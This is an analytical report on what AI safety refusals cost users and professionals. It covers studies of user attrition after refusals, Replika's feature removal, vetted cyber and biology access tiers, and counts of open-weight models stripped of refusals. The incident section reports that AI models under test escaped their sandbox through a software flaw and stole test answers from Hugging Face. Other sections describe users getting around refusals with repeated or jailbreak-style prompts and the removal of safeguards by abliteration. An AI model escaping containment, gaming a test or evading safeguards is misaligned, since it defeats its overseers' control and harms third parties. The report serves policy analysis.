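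These votes are better evidence of which responses people prefer than of whether they would switch chatbots. A voter sees the refusal next to another model's response, while someone using a single chatbot has no such comparison. Ethical refusals also made up only 2.7% of responses, so even a 37-point penalty on each would lower the average model's overall win rate by only about one point. The effect would be far larger for a model that refused much more often, or for a user who kept asking about the same sensitive subject.

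### Whether people leave

People who send risky prompts tend to give up sooner even without a refusal, so comparing conversations with and without refusals isn't enough to show whether a refusal makes people stop. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, avoids this problem by using the randomness in how chatbots choose their words, which means the same model sometimes refuses a request that it answers on another occasion. For instance, two people in his data sent one model an identical request for a violent speech by a gangster. The model refused one of them, who stopped there, and answered the other, who carried on.

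The quantity he estimates is

τ = *E*[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *T* = 1],

where *T* = 1 means that the model's first response was a refusal, *Y*(1) is 1 if the user writes again after a refusal and 0 if not, and *Y*(0) is the same for an answer. In words, τ is the change in the share of users who continue, averaged over the conversations that actually began with a refusal. Nobody can observe both outcomes in one conversation. Kireyev fills in the missing one from conversations with similar prompts, comparing their meaning and a score for how risky they look.

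He applied the method to 15 models on two public collections of conversations, one covering general traffic and the other with a larger share of risky conversations. In both, he analysed only prompts with at least a slight sign of risk. He got reasonably precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and collection. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. He found no clear effect in the other six. The table gives some of the results for OpenAI's models.

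| Model | Sample | Change in share of users who continue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Extra risky | −17.4 points |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | Extra risky | −13.4 points |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | Extra risky | −9.8 points |
| GPT-4o | General | −7.6 points |
| GPT-4o | Extra risky | −2.9 points |
| GPT-4o mini | General | −1.0 points (no clear effect) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Extra risky | +8.2 points (no clear effect) |

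The adjustment makes a large difference for some models. Users of the open-weight model Koala-13B were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but Kireyev attributes only about three of those points to the refusal, and that estimate isn't clearly different from zero. Some feature of the prompts that he didn't measure could still affect both refusals and whether users continue. In six of the 13 combinations, such a feature would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result, while the other seven results are less secure.

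The odd result for GPT-3.5 Turbo shows that users can stay without being satisfied. After a refusal, 78% of non-blank messages repeated the forbidden request or pushed it further, and 17% used jailbreak-style tactics, compared with 5% after an answer. Many users also sent blank messages, which made the model try again and often produced what it had just refused to write. These users didn't need an unrestricted version as long as repeated attempts worked.

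Users who end a conversation after a refusal haven't necessarily stopped using the product. They may open another chatbot, use a search engine or lose interest, and the logs look the same in each case. Both collections come from free services popular with enthusiasts and testers, so paying customers may behave differently. The total effect could also be small. If a model refused in 3% of conversations and each refusal lowered the chance of continuing by 10 percentage points, three more conversations in every thousand would end early.

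Repeated failures might still lead users to quit. Kireyev cites research on a bank's chatbot in which about 45% of the users who gave up for good did so after a single breakdown in the conversation, and 90% after three or fewer. But those breakdowns weren't safety refusals, and a bank customer can phone the branch instead.

### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

A refusal blocks one request, but removing a feature can take away something people have used every day for years. The best-studied case is Replika, an app whose users talk to an AI companion. About half of the users had a romantic relationship with their companion, and subscribers, who paid $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life, could engage in erotic role-play.

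On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content. The company faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users in every country. Chatbots that had responded to users' sexual advances the day before now replied "let's change the subject". Users described heartbreak and rejection on Reddit, where moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

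De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, studied how attached people had become and how the change affected them. They surveyed 101 users, comparing the companion with others in their lives, such as a close friend, a relative, a colleague and a favourite brand. Active users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of any other technology. The respondents were volunteers from Reddit forums about Replika, so they were probably more attached than the average user.

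The researchers then compared Reddit posts from before and after the update. The share related to mental health rose fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65%, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), which summarises the findings. This is strong evidence that the update upset people, though a count of posts can't show how many were affected or for how long. The moderators' warnings may have prompted some of the posts.

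De Freitas and colleagues argue that users mourned because they felt a colder stranger had replaced their original companion. If so, losing one feature damaged the rest of the product too, including non-sexual conversations. The researchers also measured how much people valued the product after an unwelcome change. They expected the value to fall, as it did when Coca-Cola introduced New Coke, but they considered that effect well known and focused on grief.

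On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Replika let users who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version. People who joined later didn't get the option, but this compromise did them fairly little harm because they had no old companion to miss. A developer that restricts a product from the start should likewise cause less distress than one that restricts it later, even if the final product is the same.

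None of this shows how many people cancelled their subscriptions or moved to another companion app. Two of the forums where the researchers found participants were called "replika_uncensored" and "replikarefuge", so some users had at least formed communities in response to the restriction. But strong attachment can also keep people on the same app, because a rival might allow erotic role-play but couldn't supply the same companion with the same shared history.

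### Demand for stricter systems

Other Replika users wanted less sexual content, and for them the removal of erotic role-play addressed a problem. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of users' complaints about the app, includes 23 complaints (2.9%) about inappropriate role-play. Some came from self-described minors who said the companion continued to sexualise them after they told it their age. One user complained that the app began by trying to sell them a $110 subscription to see nude pictures.

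User surveys can also miss the people a restriction protects. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, has allowed erotic content for some time. Shrivastava reports in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again* that people used it to "digitally undress" women in photographs without their consent, and that researchers also found sexualised images of people who appeared to be minors. A satisfaction score would have counted those requests as successes because the users got what they asked for.

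Evidence about businesses is less direct. Some need a supplier they can hold to account, according to the analysis of DeepSeek R1's release. This gives them a reason to choose a company that monitors and restricts its product, even if they dislike the refusals. For example, a bank may want its public chatbot to avoid sex and politics while its own programmers complain about blocked requests.

### Adult modes and age limits

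Developers have since tried to offer different limits to adults and children. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT in October 2025. The company planned to launch it that December, but then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026. According to The Independent's *ChatGPT will now predict your age*, the mode would permit erotica and depictions of violence but still ban deepfakes, non-consensual content and illegal acts.

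OpenAI then postponed the launch of ChatGPT's adult mode again without giving a new date. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* reports that a spokesperson told the news site Axios the company still believed in "treating adults like adults" but had higher priorities, including making the model more intelligent and more personal. In early September 2026, the mode still had no launch date and the usual limits on erotic content applied to everyone, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica. Evidently, either the demand wasn't strong enough to make the mode a priority for OpenAI or the risks looked too great.

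The age check needed for an adult mode is already running. Since January 2026, ChatGPT has estimated whether each user is under 18 from signs such as how old the account is and when the person uses it. Tom's Guide notes complaints from adults whom ChatGPT mistook for teenagers. To correct such a false positive, the user has to give up some privacy by uploading an identity document or sending a selfie to a company called Persona. People who want erotic conversations may be especially unwilling to identify themselves, so some of them might look for an anonymous alternative even if an adult mode were available.

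The limits have become stricter for children. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens, which avoids romantic language and doesn't suggest that it has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). OpenAI tries to enrol all young users automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). Common Sense Media, which advises parents on children's use of technology, then tested the product and found that its guardrails weren't working as promised (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). Parents who wanted a restricted system may therefore not have got one, while adults whom OpenAI mistook for teenagers were still inconvenienced.

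### Where role-play takes place

Records of model use come closer to showing where users go. OpenRouter passes requests to more than 300 models from over 60 providers, so its customers can easily switch models. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic in *State of AI*, a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z. Role-play made up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models handled, and programming another 15–20%.

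Role-play also shifted towards open models during 2025.

| Models handling role-play | May 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | About 70% | 42% |
| Open, developed outside China | 22% | 43% |
| Open, developed in China | 8% | About 15% |

Aubakirova and colleagues think lighter content filters are one of the attractions of open models. The usage data fit that explanation, but closed models still handled a lot of role-play. Open models accounted for about a third of OpenRouter's traffic, so by a rough calculation from the study's figures, role-play made up nearly a fifth of closed-model traffic there.

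Closed models' falling share of role-play doesn't necessarily mean that users left them. If the total amount of role-play grew by two-thirds between May and late 2025, closed models would have handled as much at the end as at the beginning, and all the growth would have gone to open ones. The study also counts tokens rather than people, so a single companion app with many customers could move a large volume of traffic by changing its supplier, and its customers might never know.

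The category also combines adult content with role-playing games and other creative dialogue, much of which a closed model would not refuse to write. The researchers couldn't read the conversations. An automated tool assigned the categories from the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, in a sample of about 0.25% of traffic from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount.

Lower prices could also explain why people choose open models for role-play. Role-play can go on for hours, so a hobbyist who pays by the token has good reason to pick a cheap model that writes well enough, and open models are often cheaper. Developers can also train them to keep a character consistent. Privacy attracts people as well, since a model on someone's own computer sends nothing to a company. OpenRouter's records don't include use on personal computers, so they may understate how much role-play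 happens on open models. They also can't show how many people would return to a closed model if it dropped its restrictions but kept the same price and still logged conversations.

Votes on LMArena avoid much of this difficulty, because voters use both models for free on the same website. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used these votes to estimate how refusals affect the choice between models. Closed models gave better answers and kept the larger share of the market overall, despite refusing more often. But their refusals let weaker open models compete for risky prompts, which suggests that restrictions themselves shift some demand to less restricted models.

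Kireyev and Vitorino also estimate that a rule requiring every model to refuse the same things could increase closed models' share. People with risky prompts would then gain less by choosing a weaker open model, so some would stay with the closed one. Such a rule would be much easier to enforce on companies that host models for others than on people who run a model at home.

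## Professionals blocked by safeguards, and programmes that give them wider access

A model's refusal can stop security researchers and biologists from doing their jobs, and some security researchers say they have switched models because of refusals. Developers have responded by offering vetted professionals versions of their models with fewer limits.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 an AI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's servers, then collected access keys and spread through several internal groups of servers over a weekend.

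Hugging Face wanted AI agents to go through the log of the attack, which held more than 17,000 events. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which included real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the servers that controlled the operation. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own hardware. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

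Hugging Face did not name the models that refused. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) refers to one model from a leading American company, although Hugging Face wrote of "models" and "providers". DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, had carried out the attack. OpenAI had been running them on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with reduced refusals and without the classifiers that customers face. The models escaped from the test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and took them from its database. In its account, OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already begun reconstructing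 the attack with open-source models when the two companies made contact, but doesn't discuss the refusals.

The attacker therefore had an unrestricted version while the defender had a restricted one. OpenAI itself had lifted the limits for a test, so nobody had switched to a substitute in order to attack Hugging Face. The case is good evidence that restrictions can block urgent, legitimate work, but it is not evidence of how many criminals switch models.

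It is also hard to say how much Hugging Face lost. The company compared GLM-5.2 with doing the analysis by hand, not with a stronger model, and it didn't report how long the failed attempts took. It also saw an advantage in using GLM-5.2, because the attack data and stolen credentials didn't have to leave its own systems. Hugging Face may have lost little because it had the hardware and expertise to switch quickly, and a company without them might have lost much more.

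### Whether to loosen restrictions or reallocate access

A Reuters report published by CNA quotes people on both sides of the argument that followed, including two critics of restricting defenders. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's co-founder, wrote that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions, "especially open ones". His company hosts open models, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting fellow at King's College London, said that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage. He expects the disadvantage to grow as open models improve.

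Olejnik's argument is strongest when attackers can use a substitute that defenders can't. Hugging Face could run the same open-weight model as any attacker, so in that respect the restriction didn't put it at a disadvantage. A small business that lacks powerful servers or forbids Chinese models would be worse off. One reader commenting on Hugging Face's post asked whether a firm with little hardware could do a useful analysis with a much smaller model. Another replied that GLM-5.2 itself runs on four small machines at moderate cost.

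Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, told Reuters that the safeguards were giving competitors an opening, but he opposed removing them. He wants developers to decide which capabilities particular users can access instead of applying the same refusals to everyone. As a reason for caution, Reuters notes that attackers in recent breaches successfully presented their work to models as defensive. Even a request to analyse a log is dual-use, because an intruder could submit a record of his own attack and ask which actions left traces.

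Hugging Face's formal statement is closer to Kothari's position than its co-founder's post is. In it, the company says the incident is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advises defenders to set up a capable model on their own hardware before they need one. *When guardrails go wrong*, another DeepLearning.AI article, likewise accepts refusals of clearly criminal requests but criticises the refusal in this incident.

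Giving Hugging Face wider access would have been enough here, because it is a well-known company and a developer could have confirmed its identity and need in advance. OpenAI admitted the company to its trusted access programme after the incident, but a company under attack can't wait days for approval. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that security teams shouldn't assume their tools will work on real attack material.

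The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) also pointed out that an American company had relied on a Chinese model after trying American ones. Reuters reports that the publicity helped Z.ai, whose model, GLM-5.2, was already climbing the usage charts on OpenRouter. But GLM-5.2 is also cheap and nearly as good at programming as the leading American models, so its growth doesn't measure how many people were using it to avoid refusals.

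### Testimony from security researchers

Several researchers described similar problems in Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026). Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat and founded the conference Offensive AI Con, complained that even in the programmes with relaxed limits, answers were inconsistent and the limits changed almost from one day to the next. He thought the time researchers waste negotiating with a model pushes serious people towards downloadable ones such as GLM.

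Defenders ask for exploits because a working one proves that a flaw is real and worth repairing, according to Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group. An automated scan may report many possible flaws, some of them harmless or imaginary. Anley compared the technology to a hammer, which builders need but which can also be used as a weapon. If he is right, a model that finds flaws but never tests them leaves defenders to check which ones need repair.

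Mark Dowd, a prominent researcher, objected to large private companies deciding on their own what security work is acceptable. His objection would still apply if those companies made their classifiers more accurate or ran a vetting programme.

Some complaints concern ordinary programming. Matt Suiche, a security specialist, told TechCrunch that just asking Fable 5 to write secure code caused a downgrade to the older Opus model (TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026)). He thought the safeguards reacted to any word associated with cybersecurity, but he was inferring this from the outside, and Anthropic uses trained classifiers, not a list of words. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it said its newest cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives. Part of that drop came from the decision to let Fable 5.1 look for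 vulnerabilities.

Fewer refusals would probably change little for some security researchers. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of CrowdFense, called the vetting programmes infantilising, but he keeps vulnerability research and exploit writing on local models because he worries that a valuable flaw could leak from a hosted service or end up in a future model's training data. His team still uses the leading models for reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates). Another researcher, Giuseppe Cali, prefers to find flaws himself and uses AI to understand code and build supporting tools.

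An anonymous researcher at a maker of smartphone components said that, for users outside Anthropic's access programme, the tools become almost useless once they detect security work.

Government restrictions also drew complaints. After the export controls of June 2026, Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, said the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research" (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026)). Dozens of security leaders warned that the controls might weaken American defences. They also worried about the future, because a company has less reason to build a product that is good at finding flaws if it expects the government to withdraw it for that ability.

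### Biologists, and the limits of testimony

In biology, much of the evidence comes from Anthropic. The company says it knew that blocking almost all biology questions on Fable 5 would frustrate legitimate users. *Claude accelerates protein design* reports results in protein design and analytical chemistry that Anthropic's own researchers obtained with a combination of Mythos and Opus models. It describes the tasks as representative of early drug development, and acknowledges that such research was blocked in the company's most capable model at the time. Outside scientists were therefore not permitted to attempt the same work with the same tools.

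pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash when people learned that Fable 5 rerouted biology and chemistry questions, but attributes it to AI researchers. An AI researcher's objection in principle is weaker evidence than a biologist's account of an experiment that took longer.

None of this testimony shows how common the problem is. People whose work goes smoothly have little reason to contact a journalist, and journalists writing about refusals look for people who have met them. The researchers quoted also tend to work on exploits, where restrictions are tightest, while most corporate security staff spend more time on alerts and patches. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) says "many" defenders were meeting high refusal rates but gives no rate. The accounts of a few people who moved to GLM don't show what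 share of their colleagues did the same, or whether those who moved stopped using American models altogether, since Stagno's team, for example, uses both.

Security teams could supply better numbers. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* advises them to record how often their models refuse, because a team that relies on a hosted model for routine defence needs to avoid unexpected blocks. If many organisations published these records, sorted by task, researchers could estimate the lost usefulness directly. The organisations would also need to record what happened after each refusal, since an analyst who rewords a prompt and gets an answer loses far less than one who abandons the task.

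### The dispute with the Department of Defense

A very large customer can try to negotiate a restriction away. Early in 2026, the US Department of Defense wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Better classifiers could not have settled the dispute, because it was about the terms of use.

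At the end of February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same day. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California blocked the measures while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

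The customer turned from a developer that kept its limits to a rival, which looks like displacement. But OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If so, the department may have cared as much about who had the final say as about the limits. A few months later, the same government instead demanded that Anthropic strengthen its safeguards before restoring public access to Fable 5.

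### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

Most professionals can't negotiate their own terms, so developers have set up standard programmes. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, lifted some limits for individuals and organisations the company had vetted. In August OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders, and divided access into two tiers.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends that most defenders start with the Blue tier, which gives them general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for authorised defensive work. The Red tier provides models that OpenAI trained specifically for cybersecurity, and covers authorised vulnerability research, exploit testing and security testing.

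Press reports differ on whether Blue removes Sol's system-level safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* says that Blue keeps them, while Axios says that it removes them. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* agrees with Axios but adds that Sol can still refuse some highly dual-use requests. Such refusals are plausible because Sol also learned to refuse in training.

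OpenAI's latest specialised model has abilities as well as permissions that its general model lacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which announced the model for Daybreak Red in November, describes it as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI says it outperforms the general model, GPT-6 Astra, on most cybersecurity tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. In the spring, by contrast, OpenAI had said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant mainly to refuse less. People without access to the Red tier now miss the benefit of specialised training, even if they persuade Astra to cooperate.

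OpenAI says the model found at least 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. The company added checks after the Hugging Face attack. Users must meet extra identity and account security requirements, the model checks in with OpenAI more often during high-risk work, and OpenAI monitors it for rule-breaking. The training included a simulation of the July incident.

OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. It also offers defenders $1 billion in credits, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*. Approved partners such as Accenture can build the models into security products and services they sell to others, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. A small business could then benefit from Blue or Red without having its own expert operate the model.

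### Anthropic's Glasswing and Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. In April 2026 it began by giving the model to 11 large partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could use the model to search their own systems and open-source software for flaws, examine finished programs without the source code, and carry out penetration tests. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

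About 150 organisations joined later, from more than 15 countries and from sectors such as energy, water and healthcare. Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were also admitted.

The Cyber Verification Program served a wider group of security teams, but for most of its first six months it removed some limits only on the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced in August that the programme would begin to include Mythos. On 6 October Anthropic merged the programme with Glasswing and created three tiers. Glasswing's members move into the most permissive tier.

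The table compares Anthropic's tiers, as described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), with OpenAI's two.

| Tier | Who it is for | What it allows | What stays blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | Finding flaws, analysing malware, investigating incidents, checking patches | Some highly dual-use requests |
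| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Vetted users doing advanced research | Testing exploits and security with specialised models | Work outside the authorised scope |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Security teams, smaller security firms, open-source maintainers, and individuals with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, finding and confirming flaws | Penetration testing and simulated attacks |
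| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations that test security, including government teams | Everything in Defense Access, plus authorised penetration testing and simulated attacks | Deploying ransomware, testing high-risk safety systems |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | A small group authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight software | Testing those high-risk systems | Fewest blocks of the three |

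Anthropic verifies applicants and asks for proof of the security controls that each tier requires. It aims to answer applications for Defense Access within a few days. A Red Team review may take a few weeks, and qualifying organisations get Defense Access while they wait. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for Specialized Access.

Members also accept closer supervision, which LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes as trading more surveillance for fewer filters. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain data so it can look for misuse, although organisations already allowed to use its strongest models without retention can keep that exemption for now. Anthropic plans to let companies store the data in cloud systems they control, where automated checks would run. This might satisfy a bank that can't hand over client records, but it might not reassure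 Stagno, since the model would still run on somebody else's computers.

### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Vetting is harder to replace with better filters in biology, because medical research sometimes requires working with dangerous material. Anthropic gives two examples in its August post on Fable 5. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the germ it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Even if a classifier interpreted such requests perfectly, the decision to allow them would still depend on whether the person asking could be trusted.

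Anthropic developed its biology access programme with the US government and said in September that it would soon open enrolment. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser safeguards for biology. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, researchers apply through the programme for the company's newest Mythos model, which it offers only to vetted organisations. The programme matters to drug developers because their work stayed blocked on Fable 5 even after the August update.

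The scores on that page suggest that lifting safeguards often helps professionals more than a stronger model does. On a test of designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, while the cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% without safeguards. Anthropic could therefore restore most of what a protein designer needs by lifting the limits on Opus alone. On a broader test of scientific computing tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and the public version, Fable 5.2, scored 74.6%, so the restrictions make little difference to science in general, and the programme matters mainly to people in the blocked fields.

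### How much usefulness vetted access restores

Anthropic published a direct test of the cybersecurity tiers, in which Opus 5.5 had five attempts at each of ten challenges that require planning and carrying out a multi-stage attack. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds a comparison with the model running without safeguards.

| Level of access | Attempts blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
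|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| No safeguards | None | 67.6% |

Red Team Access seems to restore all the performance lost to the safeguards, at least on these challenges. The estimate is rough because there were only ten challenges, so the true success rate could plausibly be 10 points higher or lower. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on the same benchmark. Most of a professional's gain therefore comes from lifting the limits on Opus 5.5, and moving to the stronger Mythos 5.2 adds about nine points.

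The challenges are attacks, which Defense Access is supposed to block, so its low score doesn't mean that it fails defenders. A test of its value would measure how often it still blocks work it is meant to allow, such as analysing malware or reading the log of an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. An investigator's questions often contain the same commands as an attack, so many of the remaining false positives may occur at the boundary between Defense and Red Team.

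The access has proved useful in practice. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software itself, and more than 33,000 of the total have been rated critical or high in severity. The figures come from 33 reports covering only some of the partners, and Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher.

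That is an average of about 3,900 flaws per report, though a few very large companies may account for most of them. The partners also classified their findings differently. The total doesn't show how many flaws the same teams would have found with an ordinary model or an open-weight one. It reflects the model's power and the teams' expertise as well as any effect of lifting restrictions.

Complaints have continued. Thompson ran into inconsistent limits inside the relaxed programmes. Some researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them behind attackers who use open-weight models with the refusals removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA. A vetted tier that still blocks a few requests may not be enough to bring these researchers back, particularly if they can't predict which requests it will block.

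### Whom the programmes leave out

The clearest gap is in access for independent researchers. Anthropic accepts them for Defense Access if they have a record of reporting vulnerabilities, but excludes them from Red Team Access. A skilled newcomer therefore has to build a reputation without the tools that established researchers use. There are reasons to favour companies, which have contracts that show which systems they may test and somebody to hold responsible if an employee misuses the model. But a researcher whom Anthropic turns away can download an open-weight model the same day.

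Smaller firms can get access more easily than they could under Glasswing, which began with some of the world's largest companies. They may qualify for Defense Access, and they can buy products that contain the models. Prices are also lower. Mythos Preview was to cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the free credits ran out, while Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40. But a two-person company still has to assemble proof of its security controls, whereas a bank's security department probably has such proof on file.

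Foreign organisations depend on the American government as well as the developer for access. After the June export controls, American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, and DIGIT reports that Anthropic was still negotiating access for international members of Glasswing. The government's role in reviewing applicants for Specialized Access could create the same difficulty. A foreign electricity company needs to test its grid as much as an American one does, but it may hesitate to rely on a tool that another country can withdraw overnight, a risk that a somewhat weaker open-weight model doesn't carry.

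The programmes also leave out people who don't know they will need them. A hospital or school hit by ransomware may never have thought of applying. Hugging Face analysed its logs within hours, so even a wait of a few days for access would have been too long. Developers could reduce this problem with an emergency route that confirms an organisation's identity by phone and grants Defense Access for a week. The risk would be limited because that tier blocks most attacks, but criminals would certainly try to impersonate victims.

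### What a vetted account is worth to a thief

The test of the tiers also suggests what a thief would gain from a stolen account. Opus 5.5 completed none of the attacks with an ordinary account, 8% with a Defense account and 68% with a Red Team one. So the extra checks for Red Team Access are sensible. It is also sensible to keep ransomware blocked at that tier, because legitimate testers rarely need to deploy it and a thief might try to.

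Admitting more organisations increases the chance that someone will break into one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has a 0.1% chance per year of losing control of its access, independently of the others. With 200 members, roughly the size of Glasswing, the chance of at least one loss in a year is 18%. With 3,000 members it is 95%. At that size the developer has to expect a theft, and the harm depends on how quickly it notices. Stored prompts help the developer detect a theft and investigate it afterwards, so exempting a customer from data retention makes both harder.

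The organisations that most urgently need wider access may also be the least able to protect their accounts. During the July attack, the intruder collected several of Hugging Face's credentials. If one of them had unlocked a model with fewer limits, the intruder could have used the company's defensive tool against it. A company that asks for wider access during an intrusion should get it on a clean machine with new keys, and the developer should watch that account closely until the intruder is gone.

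## Open-weight models modified to remove refusals

People can download an open-weight model even if no developer will vet them. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove the refusals its developer trained into it, and more than a thousand accounts on Hugging Face have published models altered in this way. Researchers can count these models fairly easily, but it is much harder to learn who uses them or whether those people would have stayed with a commercial model that refused less.

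### How many modified models exist

Garcia, May and colleagues at the AI security company 10a Labs give the most detailed count of open-weight models modified to remove refusals in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). They searched Hugging Face for 55 terms and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results and discarded about 30% as irrelevant, leaving 12,360 pages published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Only 3,471 of these pages held an original modified model. Another 8,164 held compressed copies, which need less memory and so run on ordinary computers, and the rest held merged models and harmful training data. Nobody checked GPT-5's decisions by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

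In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified uncensored models by what they were made from instead of by keywords. Many pages on Hugging Face don't say whether a model refuses anything, but they often name the model it came from and the data used to train it. The researchers used this information to link 17,104 models. They started with 1,218 that they knew to be uncensored and trained a program to work out which of the others probably were too. For example, a model is a likely candidate if somebody made it by training an uncensored model on a dataset of harmful answers. The program identified 11,598 uncensored models. The researchers found no mistakes in a random sample of 84, which makes an error rate above about 3.5% unlikely.

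However, their definition covers any model without proper safeguards, whether or not anyone removed them. The most popular model on their list, Mistral-7B-v0.1, has over 19 million downloads and never had any moderation.

Garcia and colleagues also summarise a study by Sokhansanj (2025), who profiled 8,608 modified models. He found that such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, and that the most productive 5% of producers had made 60% of the models. In May 2026, WXXI News reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the modification tool Heretic, said in The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads in total.

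| Source | What the figure covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Modified models on Hugging Face | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | Any model without safeguards, including copies and some unmodified models | 11,598 |
| Garcia and colleagues | Original modified models only | 3,471 |
| Garcia and colleagues | Originals, copies, merged models and datasets | 12,360 |
| Hugging Face's listing | Models labelled as abliterated | Over 6,000 |
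| Weidmann | Models made with Heretic | Over 3,500 |

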